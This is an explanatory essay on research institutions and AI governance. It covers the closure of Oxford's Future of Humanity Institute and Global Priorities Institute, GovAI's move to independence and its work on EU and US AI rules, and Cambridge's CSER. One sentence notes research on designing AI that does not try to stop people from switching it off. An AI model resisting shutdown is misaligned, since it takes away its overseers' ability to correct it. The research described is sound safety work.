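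Carla Cremer, a former research scholar who became a critic, told Ough that Bostrom's autocratic leadership kept him from noticing that things were going wrong. She considered stubbornness a virtue in a philosopher but a fault in someone leading an institute through university politics. Senior staff seem to have partly agreed, since they discussed having Bostrom direct the research while a chief executive took over management, but they did not carry out the plan.

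Cotton-Barratt's letter came after the freeze, so it cannot have caused it. But it supports the charge of neglect, because he knew the institute from the inside and had no wish to destroy it. Flynn, who also dealt with the faculty for years, puts more of the blame on Oxford. The two sides agree on most of the facts, but they disagree about whether a more attentive director could have won the faculty over, and nobody can now find out.

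### Size, and what counts as good work

In personal comments quoted in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, Sandberg compares Oxford to a coral reef with many little holes where colourful fish can hide, and the institute to a fish that grew too big for its hole. The dates support him. The large grant came in 2018, and staff numbers peaked just before the pandemic. When the faculty imposed the freeze in 2020, it was acting as employer and accountant for an institute larger than itself.

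The faculty also had reason to wonder what it gained in return. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of the institute, told Ough that philosophers' "currency" was peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while the institute's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". British universities have a financial reason to prefer papers, because part of their research funding depends on periodic assessments of their staff's publications. Bostrom saw the difference as cultural. He said that a faculty that hires someone to teach ancient philosophy expects to replace them with another ancient philosophy teacher 40 years later, while he wanted to change subjects whenever something more important turned up.

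The institute's admirers find it hard to believe that Oxford did not value such a famous group. In the forum discussion, one of them listed the ideas it had originated or developed. Another commenter replied that an ordinary philosophy faculty would see a very short list of papers for nearly two decades of work. Cotton-Barratt suggested that the institute had benefited from Oxford's prestige and would eventually have added more to it than it had gained. He may well have been right about the long run, but the faculty had to handle the paperwork in the meantime.

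This difference in values dated from 2005, so it cannot alone explain why the faculty acted in 2020. It probably mattered more as the institute grew, because the unrestricted grants removed much of the pressure to write conventional papers just as the administrative burden rose.

### Scandal and money

The freeze began about two years before FTX collapsed and more than two years before Bostrom published the email, so neither scandal caused it. Either could still have affected what happened in 2023. Bostrom says that when he asked, the university told him the email had nothing to do with the closure. Oxford has not contradicted him, but an institution defending a decision would probably deny a link whether or not there was one.

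The email probably also harmed the institute indirectly. For about seven months, the university would discuss the institute's future only with its director, Bostrom, whom it had suspended. The institute needed a new host during that time, but even a sympathetic department might have hesitated while effective altruism, the movement outsiders associated with the institute, was in disgrace and Bostrom was under investigation for racism. When the university cleared him in August, only a few months remained before the faculty's decision on the contracts.

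Lack of money is the least plausible explanation. One commenter in the forum discussion guessed from the published grants that the institute still had at least £10 million in 2020, which is consistent with the unspent grant of 2018. Neither the university nor Open Philanthropy seems to have said publicly what happened to the remainder.

At a farewell gathering in an Oxford pub, Ord said that the institute's death had been "over-determined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. That description is generous and perhaps a little too tidy, because the causes had different effects. Rapid growth overloaded a faculty with which Bostrom had spent little time building goodwill. The freeze then drove away the people who might have kept the institute going, leaving little to defend by 2023.

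### What Oxford said

In a statement printed in the Oxford Times, the university said that it regularly considers the best structures for its academic research and that, after such consideration, "the decision was made to close the Future of Humanity Institute". It recognised the institute's important contribution to an emerging field and said that researchers elsewhere in the university would probably continue the work. When Ough sent the university detailed questions, it replied with the same statement.

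The wording doesn't say who made the decision. The Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement attributes both the freeze and the refusal to renew contracts to the philosophy faculty, while Ough writes that the university imposed the freeze. This matters because a faculty can drop a group it finds tiresome, but only the university can decide whether to place that group elsewhere in the university.

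Oxford gave Bostrom a slightly fuller reason in private. He reports that the university said it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. This is plausible and agrees with Sandberg's remarks about the faculty's limited capacity, but it does not explain why the university could not use some of the unspent millions to hire more administrators, or why it did not find the institute another home. There may be good reasons. Research grants do not always allow a faculty to expand its own office, and temporary administrators would also have needed hiring and managing. Without the faculty's account, outsiders have only the complaints of people who lost their jobs and a university statement with almost no detail.

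### The Global Priorities Institute

The second Oxford institute to close, the Global Priorities Institute, was much more conventional. It started in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors, according to EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*. It studied how to do the most good, judged impartially, mainly through philosophy and economics and later also psychology. Its founding director was the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Her successor, the economist Eva Vivalt, wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto to do the job, and praised the academic community Greaves had built.

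The Global Priorities Institute's staff did well by ordinary academic standards. The publications listed on its closing page include papers by its philosophers in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, and papers by affiliated economists in the *American Economic Review* and *Econometrica*. The institute also ran 20 academic workshops and a programme for aspiring economists, whose alumni went on to places such as MIT, Stanford and the London School of Economics.

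It also employed critics of longtermism. *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), by David Thorstad, then a philosopher at the institute, challenged the reasoning behind Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. Suppose that every century carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction. Humanity would then survive four more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk, but none of the risk in later centuries, would raise that average to five. If the risk were only 1 per cent per century, the average would rise from 99 to 100. In both cases the gain is one century, which is valuable but not astronomical. The gain becomes enormous only if the risk later falls to a very low level and stays there, as Ord and other longtermists hope.

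Several of its researchers worked on AI. Elliott Thornley studied how to design an AI system that does useful work without trying to stop people from switching it off. Others examined whether AI systems might one day be conscious and how people should treat them if so.

The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025. In November 2024 Ough had noted that it had survived under the same philosophy faculty, and described it as less zany and more "academically legible". The comparison seemed to imply that an institute could study the distant future at Oxford as long as its staff published in the right journals. Ough repeated the point in his book, which came out in July 2025.

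The closing page contains a history, a list of publications and a sign-up form for news of future projects, but no reason for the closure. Neither Oxford nor the institute's main funder appears to have published one. A lack of money is an obvious possible explanation, since the institute relied heavily on grants. Open Philanthropy gave £2,065,000 towards its operating costs and, at some point after February 2023, recommended two more grants totalling £2,395,000. These grants show that the funder still supported the institute after the FTX collapse, but not whether it later stopped or whether the institute asked for more.

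The Global Priorities Institute may also have had trouble with the faculty. Some of its Open Philanthropy money went through Effective Ventures, the charity that sponsored GovAI, so it had at least one way to pay for support without using the university's accounts. That may have spared it some of the older institute's problems. The staff may also have decided that seven years was enough, or the institute may have been unable to find another director. No public evidence supports any of these explanations, and people who cite the closure as proof that Oxford turned against effective altruism are guessing.

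The Global Priorities Institute published in good journals, which may have helped it avoid a public quarrel, but it still closed. Its closure makes it less likely that academic respectability would have saved the Future of Humanity Institute.

### A closure without AI

Universities also close research institutes that have nothing to do with AI or effective altruism. On 23 February 2026 University College London (UCL) announced that it would disband its Institute of Advanced Studies at the end of July. The institute, founded in 2015, hosted several dozen research fellows, mostly in the arts and humanities, and more than 20 research centres and networks on subjects such as genocide, gender and racism. UCL said it was closing the institute because it was not sustainable "in its current form" (Times Higher Education, *UCL axes ‘utopian’ Institute of Advanced Studies*, 2026).

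The London institute was in a similar position to the Oxford ones. It worked across many disciplines, and its own members said its impact was often impossible to measure. Such an institute is vulnerable when a university has to save money, because no single department needs it to teach a degree. Its supporters called it a "utopian island" surrounded by hard facts and numbers, and Bostrom's staff might well have described theirs the same way.

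University College London, however, gave a financial reason and set aside the rest of the academic year for winding down. The Future of Humanity Institute had millions unspent, and some of its staff learned of the closure from an IT worker. The London case makes it more plausible that Oxford could close a cross-disciplinary institute without being hostile to its ideas. But one example cannot show how often this happens or explain why Oxford refused to let a well-funded institute hire.

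### Work that did not happen

Some of the losses came years before the closure. In 2020 Jan Kulveit led the institute's COVID-19 forecasting project, whose website reached 10,000 users a day. He wanted to produce forecasts for the whole world over a longer period, which could have warned governments of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the university found it too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit intended to hire outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

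Some of the institute's staff think this delay led to deaths. That is possible but hard to establish, since many other groups were forecasting the pandemic and governments often ignored the forecasts they had. Kulveit made a more modest claim, telling Ough that universities process grants too slowly for a crisis, and he worried that the same would be true of other risks the institute studied. His example is more persuasive than the 308 emails because the university's procedures prevented a specific piece of work that had a willing funder.

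The freeze also ended the Research Scholars Programme, the institute's main way of training people, and Sandberg regards the loss of junior researchers as especially damaging. In its final years, the institute had started a programme on the moral status of AI systems under the philosopher Robert Long. Patrick Butlin, the lead author of one of its last major papers on AI consciousness, also worked at the Global Priorities Institute. Research on moral status lost both institutes when they closed within about 15 months of each other, though the subject has gained attention elsewhere.

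### Where the people and the subjects went

Most of the senior researchers stayed in the field. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a start-up that tries to build safe AI. Eric Drexler continued to work on AI governance and strategy. Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm, where he could pursue much the same range of interests. Bostrom told Ough that he had had his fill of academia and was enjoying being a free man.

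By 2025 Ord and his former assistant Fin Moorhouse had joined Forethought, a non-profit in Oxford that studies the transition to superintelligent AI and has no formal tie to the university. Ough calls it the Forethought Foundation, but that was the name of an older research centre. According to EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation*, that centre shut down in 2024 and is separate from the newer organisation, Forethought Research, although William MacAskill co-founded both.

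The university's prediction that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would continue the Future of Humanity Institute's work has partly come true. In November 2024 Ord was working on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, which is home to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The initiative's researchers combine technical work on AI with policy analysis. It covers only part of what the institute did, and it has a much clearer purpose. Its position in the university may also help, since a group at the school does not have to convince philosophers to hire computer scientists.

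Former members disagree about how much the world lost when the institute closed. Flynn is angry at Oxford but thinks the institute's mission is now safe because dozens of organisations have taken it up. Bostrom has written that the institute had largely served its purpose. Sandberg believes it could have achieved far more, but is glad it did not live on only to keep itself going. He passes on a friend's suggestion that perhaps every organisation should close after 20 years and start again if people still need it.

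Cremer is less sentimental about the institute, and told Ough that much of its research was of low quality and perhaps even harmful to the understanding of global risk. She thought it treated AI, pandemics and climate change as separate dangers when it should have asked which institutions and incentives were producing all of them. The institute usually replied that such an inquiry was worthwhile but unlikely to bring quick results, especially from a small group. Her criticism would also apply to many of its successors, since most specialise in a single risk.

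By 2024, research on AI safety and governance had grown well beyond FHI, its first home, and closing the institute did little to stop it. FHI's mix of people is harder to replace. At its office in Littlegate House, a philosopher could spend the afternoon arguing with an engineer and a biologist about a question none of them had been hired to answer. Ord said at the farewell that perhaps nothing would replace that kind of organisation, and that perhaps this was all right. Admirers in California have since proposed an "FHI of the West" in Berkeley.

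## The Centre for the Governance of AI: leaving the university

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the Future of Humanity Institute's largest team, left Oxford in 2021, two and a half years before the institute closed. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, had started the group at Yale in 2016. It became a programme at the institute in 2017 and became the Centre in 2018. Its staff have given both 2016 and 2018 as the founding year.

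GovAI is now an independent think tank with offices in London and Washington. In 2025 it spent much more than the Future of Humanity Institute received in its first ten years.

### Leaving Oxford, then leaving a sponsor

GovAI left Oxford after Dafoe had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind, Google's AI company, and the university told the team that he could not hold appointments at both. According to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, the group's status as an Oxford research centre depended on him holding both, so the team decided to set up on its own. The team had considered a non-profit before, because it would need much less administration and most of GovAI's members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. The philosophy faculty's hiring freeze probably made the decision easier, although GovAI did not mention it.

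Oxford had a fair reason to refuse, because a university centre that advised governments on AI would have had a director employed by an AI company. GovAI's departure solved that problem for Oxford but not for GovAI, since Dafoe stayed on as its president.

GovAI announced its relaunch as a non-profit on 28 October 2021, with Ben Garfinkel, a member of the original Yale group, as acting director. Its separation from the Future of Humanity Institute was only partial, since Garfinkel was still a research fellow there and GovAI worked in the same building. GovAI also thanked the Centre for Effective Altruism for temporary fiscal sponsorship, which lasted about three years. Later documents name the sponsor as Effective Ventures, the charity that housed that centre.

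In his review of 2021, Garfinkel wrote that leaving Oxford had given GovAI more flexibility in hiring, fundraising, operations and the design of new programmes. The team raised $3.8 million that year. Open Philanthropy was the main supporter. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI* records one Open Philanthropy grant of $2,537,600 over two years, made through the Centre for Effective Altruism. GovAI has not published how the move affected researchers' salaries.

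GovAI's announcements emphasise the gains from leaving Oxford. The most obvious loss was the university's name, which had probably helped persuade officials to listen to little-known researchers. GovAI also lost the ability to award degrees and offer academic posts, and it had to pay for its own administration. In 2023 it spent $3.9 million, including $1.1 million on overheads, according to its *Annual Report 2023* (2024).

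GovAI's second departure came in 2024, when it left Effective Ventures. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes the new structure, in which an American charity controls a British non-profit company. The operations team more than doubled, partly to take over work the sponsor had done. The advisory board became a formal board of directors with legal authority over the organisation, and Dafoe and the researcher Ajeya Cotra left it at that point. After vetting dozens of candidates, the board added Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies technology and the balance of power, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who had once managed the Future of Humanity Institute's dealings with Oxford. Toby Ord, who had also worked at that institute, was already a member. GovAI was now legally independent, though several of its directors came from the same small circle.

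### The first full year of independence

GovAI calls 2025 its first full year as an independent organisation. It completed its first audit, covering the 2024 accounts, and almost doubled its spending. The figures below come from its last three annual reports, including the *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Year | Full-time staff at year's end | Spending | Three-month fellows | Fellowship applications |
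|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 20 | $3.9 million | 24 | 670 |
| 2024 | 30 | $6.07 million | 36 | 9,700 |
| 2025 | 40 | $11.9 million | 81 | 18,000 |

The staff numbers include visiting researchers on one-year contracts, so the permanent team is smaller than 40. Staff costs roughly doubled, from $3.6 million in 2024 to $7.1 million in 2025, but remained about 60 per cent of spending. Spending on premises and equipment rose about fourfold, from about $600,000 to $2.4 million, because GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in central London in April 2025. It had to fit out the new office, so some of that cost will not recur.

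GovAI moved to be closer to policymakers and a larger pool of recruits. Its staff use the office for seminars and receptions. In November 2025 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, spoke there at an event that also featured researchers from DeepMind and Stanford.

GovAI's main funders in 2025 were Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, alongside donors who gave through online platforms. GovAI does not publish how much each gave. In early 2024 it expected a single commitment from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, to cover most of its expenses for the next two years. GovAI has said repeatedly that it wants more donors, and in two consecutive annual reports it announced plans to hire a full-time fundraiser.

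### The fellowships

GovAI's fellows spend three months on a supervised research project, attend seminars and meet people who work in the field. The programme's first cohort had four people and little structure. In 2025 GovAI ran two cohorts in London and its first in Washington, and it planned for about 100 fellows in 2026.

GovAI's annual report gives two totals for 2025. Garfinkel writes in the introduction that 74 people took part, but the total in the chapter on training is 81. The second figure is probably right, because GovAI also reports a 125 per cent increase from 36 the previous year, which makes 81. Garfinkel may have used an earlier count or left some people out, but GovAI does not explain the difference.

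Applications rose even faster than places, so GovAI's acceptance rate fell from about one in 28 in 2023 to one in 220 in 2025. Applications rose fourteenfold in a single year, which suggests that growing interest in AI policy after ChatGPT was not the only cause. The advertising may also have changed, or applying may have become easier.

According to GovAI, about 60 per cent of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after the fellowship. Most of the others are studying, in temporary posts or working in other fields, including technical AI safety. The figure comes from GovAI's own data, and GovAI does not say how many people it counted, how many it failed to trace or what it considers a job in AI governance. The figure also cannot cover the 2025 fellows, who had all finished less than a year earlier.

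Even a perfect count of alumni in good jobs would not show how many the fellowship had helped, because people who beat hundreds of other applicants would often have found good jobs anyway. In a 2024 survey, alumni estimated on average that the programme had advanced their careers by a year and increased their future impact by half, but people are poor judges of what would have happened otherwise. GovAI could learn more by tracking applicants who narrowly missed a place.

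### Drafting Europe's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The Act leaves much of the detail open, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a Code of Practice. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, was one of them. He had previously been seconded to the British Cabinet Office.

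Three chairs and six vice-chairs led work on the code's safety and security chapter. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), lists Anderljung on its title page as a vice-chair of the fourth working group, under Marietje Schaake of Stanford. The drafters started work in October 2024, published three versions and finished in July 2025. Outside organisations attended plenary meetings, joined working groups and sent written comments. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, contributed to all four working groups.

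The safety chapter applies to companies whose models may pose systemic risk. Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimates that there are between 5 and 15 such companies worldwide. The Act requires these companies to evaluate their models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers that run them. The code explains how to do this. A company that signs it must write a safety framework and apply it to its models, so a document that companies used to publish voluntarily has become a way to comply with the law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from these developers.

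The code is voluntary, but the underlying duties are binding whether or not a company signs. A company that refuses to sign has to prove its compliance in another way, which may take more time and effort. Leading AI companies signed, according to a speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models in August 2026.

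This is strong evidence of influence, because the Commission chose Anderljung, gave him a formal role and published a text he had helped write. His personal contribution is still difficult to identify, because nine people led the drafting and the text does not show who wrote which passage. At least two of the others, Anka Reuel and Nitarshan Rajkumar, had written papers with GovAI researchers, so similar ideas could have reached the code without him.

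The code may also have changed companies' behaviour less than it seems. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft with what leading companies already did or had promised to do. Where a company already followed a measure, the code mainly made it harder to abandon, which could matter a good deal once competition pushes companies to drop voluntary promises.

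### Advice on safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to write safety frameworks. GovAI's researchers gave feedback to some of the companies and designed a scoring system for judging the frameworks. They also organised a conference with the UK AI Security Institute that November. About 100 people from companies, universities and civil society attended, and researchers presented 51 papers.

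Writing a framework is difficult because a company has to decide how dangerous a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. Luca Righetti of GovAI tried to estimate the danger from biological weapons. He considered AI systems that would enable ten more in every hundred science graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza and help them plan an attack. He estimated that such systems might raise the annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic from 0.15 to 1 per cent, and would cause an average of 12,000 additional deaths a year. That implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 divided by the 0.85-point increase in probability), so the result depends heavily on rare but enormous disasters. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work and reached similar central estimates, with great uncertainty.

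Companies can use such a calculation to decide how to respond to a test score. If a model helps graduates only slightly, ordinary safeguards may be enough, while a result like Righetti's would justify spending a lot to prevent misuse. The numbers are rough, but a company that sets a threshold without them is still guessing the same quantities.

GovAI has also criticised company policies. In 2025 its researchers examined rules that let a company weaken its safeguards in response to a competitor's release. A company can reasonably argue that its caution achieves little once a competitor's model poses the same danger. But if every company adopts such a rule, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them.

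The effect of this advice is harder to establish than Anderljung's role in the code. GovAI does not name the companies that received its feedback or say what they changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the advice improved their frameworks.

### From a paper to a number in the law

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), published in July 2023 with 24 authors, was one of GovAI's most prominent policy proposals. It argued that the most capable models create unusual problems for regulators because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent people from misusing a released model, and it is hard to stop the same abilities from spreading. The paper welcomed self-regulation as a first step but argued that governments would have to enforce standards. It suggested risk assessments before release, outside scrutiny, and continued monitoring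 after release. It also considered giving a regulator enforcement powers and requiring licences for the most capable models.

Three months later, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It required developers of very large models to notify the government, describe how they protected the models from theft and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The EU's AI Act followed in 2024 with its own requirements for developers of large models. Both resemble parts of the proposal, but neither introduced licences, the proposal's most far-reaching option.

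The order and the Act both used training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, to decide which models were large enough. Developers count it in floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps. The American threshold was 10²⁶ operations. European law presumes that a model above 10²⁵ has "high impact capabilities", which brings the extra duties. The European total probably includes fine-tuning as well as initial training, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). A group of computers performing 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second would reach the European threshold in about 29 days and the American one in about 290. The measure suits regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do.

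Lennart Heim did much of GovAI's work on compute. He arrived as a winter fellow with limited experience, became a staff researcher and later left for RAND, an American research organisation. GovAI wrote that his work had "shaped AI policy in both the US and UK", but did not name a decision he had changed.

*Frontier AI Regulation* came out before the order, and witnesses cited it in testimony to both houses of Congress. One of them, in the Senate that same July, was Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who later helped lead the drafting of the European code. This does not show that the officials drafting the order relied on the paper. GovAI's later paper, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), appeared seven months after the order. It concluded that both governments had mostly used thresholds in the way it recommended, but they had made their choices before it was published. GovAI's researchers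 may have given officials the same advice earlier in private.

In a related case, the American government clearly moved first. GovAI's report for 2023 mentions its paper on know-your-customer rules, under which cloud companies would check who is renting their computers, and adds that the government was exploring such measures. The official document it links to is from January 2021, more than two years before the paper. A hurried reader could easily conclude that GovAI started the policy, though GovAI does not claim this.

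GovAI probably helped make compute thresholds a familiar option and gave officials arguments for using them. Its annual reports do not show that its advice led officials to add a threshold to either the order or the Act.

The American government has revoked the order, so whatever GovAI achieved in Washington did not last. The European threshold was still in force in September 2026, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), but it may be becoming less useful because a model can now compensate for less training by doing more calculation each time it answers a question. An ability that once required 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴, well below the European limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that regulators also lack an independent way to check the totals companies report. GovAI's own researchers had advised that most rules should not depend on training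 compute.

### Advising companies while shaping their rules

When GovAI announced in 2021 that Dafoe would help lead it while working for DeepMind, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum saw a severe conflict of interest. The commenter argued that regulation could affect the share price of Alphabet, DeepMind's owner, so anything GovAI did or avoided doing about regulation would be open to suspicion. The commenter later withdrew a claim that Alphabet was obliged to maximise its share price, but stood by the main objection.

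In reply, a member of GovAI's team said that its policy work had rarely taken sides on whether there should be more or less regulation. GovAI had not yet decided how to manage conflicts of interest, they wrote, but it was aiming for a board on which neither industry, government nor academia held a majority. It would probably also ask people with a clear conflict to stay out of the relevant decision. The policy GovAI later published also asked people with strong conflicts not to offer opinions, and ruled out donations from for-profit organisations. The commenter welcomed this but wanted a lasting ban, because even the hope of future company money could influence researchers.

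Dafoe led DeepMind's team on long-term AI strategy and governance, and for a time also chaired GovAI's advisory board. He left the board when it gained legal authority in 2024, which removed the most obvious conflict of interest. His research had moved towards cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems could help people and machines work together, and a paper he wrote with colleagues on the subject led to a $15 million foundation. Outsiders know much less about what he changed inside DeepMind, where he may have been able to stop bad decisions that no outside adviser would have heard about.

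The objection applies to more than Dafoe. In 2024 and 2025 GovAI was advising companies on their safety frameworks while Anderljung helped draft the code those frameworks would have to satisfy. Employees of DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had also contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed rules for their own employers. Large companies can benefit from strict rules, because smaller rivals find it harder to afford compliance.

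There is a good case for allowing the overlap. People who have never seen how a company tests its models are likely to write rules that are impractical or easy to evade. The Commission also spread the work among nine experts and published every draft, so a clause that favoured the companies would have had to survive public criticism.

GovAI's safeguards deal well with money and formal decisions but do less about access and careers. A researcher who criticises a company too sharply may lose its trust, and may also want to work there one day. Two of GovAI's senior staff left for Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, and Rajkumar, Anderljung's fellow drafter, was working on international policy there by November 2025. None of this shows that anyone softened a rule, but GovAI could make that suspicion easier to test by publishing which companies it advises, on what subjects and when.

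## Cambridge: existential risk research that stayed inside a university

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) opened seven years after the Future of Humanity Institute and has outlasted it. Cambridge philosophy professor Huw Price, Astronomer Royal Martin Rees and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded CSER in November 2012. Rees had been warning since the start of the century that, for the first time in the Earth's history, one species could determine the planet's future.

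The centre had famous advisers, including Stephen Hawking, before it had many staff. According to CSER's *About us*, its first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, and the full-time team then grew quickly to fourteen. That same year, the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, awarded £10 million for a sister centre. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened in 2016 to study the opportunities and dangers of AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute, worked for both Cambridge centres. The two centres also set up a joint programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility, on the long-term effects of AI.

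### Three centres in one institute

In November 2023 the two centres joined the Centre for Human-Inspired AI in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, as announced in CSER's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023). Each centre kept its name and its own head, but they now share a manager and two co-directors. The co-directors are Stephen Cave, the Leverhulme centre's academic director, and Anna Korhonen, a professor of natural language processing who directs the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. The institute's staff directory, *People*, had 53 entries in 2026, about half of them academics.

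The School of Arts and Humanities handles job applications for CSER, so the centre does not depend on a single department's office. It can also hire people from very different fields. In autumn 2025 the Institute for Technology and Humanity introduced six new faculty members, two of them at CSER. Charlotte Hammer studies infectious diseases, and Alexandru Marcoci studies how AI affects social and democratic institutions. The philosophers on the Future of Humanity Institute's appointment panels would probably have found it hard to assess Hammer's work.

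Both are assistant professors in global risk and resilience, which is also the subject of CSER's new master's degree, a one-year MPhil that took its first students in October 2025. Students attend at least 48 hours of seminars and get ten hours of individual supervision, six of them for a dissertation. Cambridge also offers a doctorate in the subject, and CSER expects its doctoral students to present their work at the centre every year.

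Bostrom had spared his researchers from teaching so that they could think. CSER's staff give up some of that freedom because they have to run seminars and mark essays even when a more urgent question comes up. In return, they get fee-paying students and work that the university needs done every year.

### How secure the centre is

CSER is still far from permanent funding, as the director's post shows. The Future of Life Institute gave $1 million, which helped CSER offer a director five years of employment from July 2023. According to the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023), CSER could not have recruited a director without this support. Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, took the job. By November 2024 CSER was looking for his successor, because Columbia had offered him a post as vice dean for AI initiatives.

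The new post was for one year. CSER's advertisement, *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), said this would allow time to make the case for a permanent position, "conditional on the success" of the MPhil, but did not say what would count as success. The director's duties included securing the centre's "longevity" within the university, which is an odd task for someone on a one-year contract. It is unclear why the post went from five years to one when more than three years of the original plan remained. The donation may have been tied to Connelly, or the university may not have wanted to promise more before the degree had any students.

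S.M. Amadae, a political scientist, became director in March 2025. She was still director in May 2026, when she warned of a new nuclear arms race in a news item listed in the University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'*. Her appointment has lasted longer than the advertised year, though Cambridge does not seem to have announced whether it is now permanent. According to her profile, the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*, she has tenure at the University of Helsinki, so she can take more risk than most candidates could.

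The centres' major grants also have end dates. The Leverhulme Trust's £10 million was for ten years from 2016, so it should run out in 2026 unless the trust agreed to extend it. The Future of Life Institute planned to fund the director's post until mid-2028. CSER's funding for the Evidence Exchange, a project that connects civil servants with researchers, lasts until 31 July 2029.

Junior staff have much less time than that. In May 2025 CSER (2025) advertised for a part-time research assistant to support Amadae for 12 months. People on short contracts can still stay for years. Shahar Avin arrived in September 2015 and was still there in 2026, as an assistant research professor. The new assistant professors probably have better prospects than the researchers on grants, because the university needs them to teach.

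### The House of Lords inquiry

CSER's best-documented policy work began during the COVID-19 pandemic. In October 2020 the House of Lords appointed a committee to examine how Britain assesses and plans for national emergencies. Its twelve members included Rees and Des Browne, a former defence secretary and a research affiliate of CSER.

CSER staff gave the committee oral and written evidence. Catherine Rhodes, then executive director, spoke about biosecurity, and SJ Beard about technological risk. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues urged the committee not to study each hazard on its own. They divided a catastrophe into three parts: a system that people need to survive breaks down, the damage spreads across the world, and governments fail to stop it. A new disease, for example, becomes a global catastrophe only if it kills a large share of those infected, travels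 widely and escapes containment. A government that can't prevent the disease from appearing can still work on limiting its spread and containing it.

Avin and colleagues also asked for regular, open horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of future threats. They wanted Britain to seek international agreements on extreme risks, including bans on some military uses of AI, especially near nuclear weapons.

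The House of Lords committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in December 2021. The report found that the government's risk assessment neglected cascading failures and was biased against unlikely but very damaging events. It quoted Beard on the need for openness in work on future risks and cited CSER's submission on international agreements. It also proposed an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience, headed by a Chief Risk Officer. According to CSER, researchers at the centre and at the Future of Humanity Institute had recently called for such an officer.

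This was a good result for CSER, but it was competing for attention with many others. The committee received 99 written submissions and heard 85 witnesses.

Ministers replied in March 2022 in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks*. They agreed to train more officials in systems thinking and in methods for studying the future, both close to what CSER had asked for. They also accepted a recommendation to set out which international agreements Britain wanted, commit long-term money to this work and help other countries detect new diseases. That recommendation did not mention CSER's proposal on military AI. They put off a decision on the Chief Risk Officer and noted that their own reviews had already identified many of the same improvements.

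In January 2023 Baroness Neville-Rolfe, a Cabinet Office minister, told the Lords that the government had accepted nearly all the committee's recommendations at least in part. It had appointed a head of resilience but chosen not to create the independent office, according to the debate record in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023). She confirmed that the government was focusing mainly on the next five years. This was progress for CSER, which had wanted it to look beyond the two years then covered by the National Security Risk Assessment, but five years is still short for a centre concerned with human extinction. Secrecy had been one of the committee's main complaints, and later that year the UK Government published what the deputy prime minister called its most transparent public risk register ever.

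Few institutes can show such a complete paper trail from a submission to an official decision. But it is hard to say how much CSER changed, because the pandemic had already exposed the weaknesses in the system and the Royal Academy of Engineering was reviewing the same risk assessment. Rees's seat on the committee probably mattered more than the written evidence. Neville-Rolfe joked that Rees had "fathered" or perhaps "grandfathered" the report. CSER was open about his role and Browne's, but a founder and an affiliate were still helping to judge evidence from their own colleagues. Most institutes would also find this success hard to copy because they don't have a founder in Parliament.

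### What Cambridge claims for its centres

Cambridge has also described the centres' influence in case studies for the national assessment that helps decide its research funding. One of these, *Existential Risk*, reports that CSER's researchers created a parliamentary group on future generations and advised on a draft bill to protect those generations' interests. Lord Bird, who led the campaign for the bill, said that neither the campaign nor the draft would have existed without the centre. Institutes rarely obtain such direct testimony that their work made a difference. But Bird also co-chaired the parliamentary group CSER had created, and a draft bill has no legal force.

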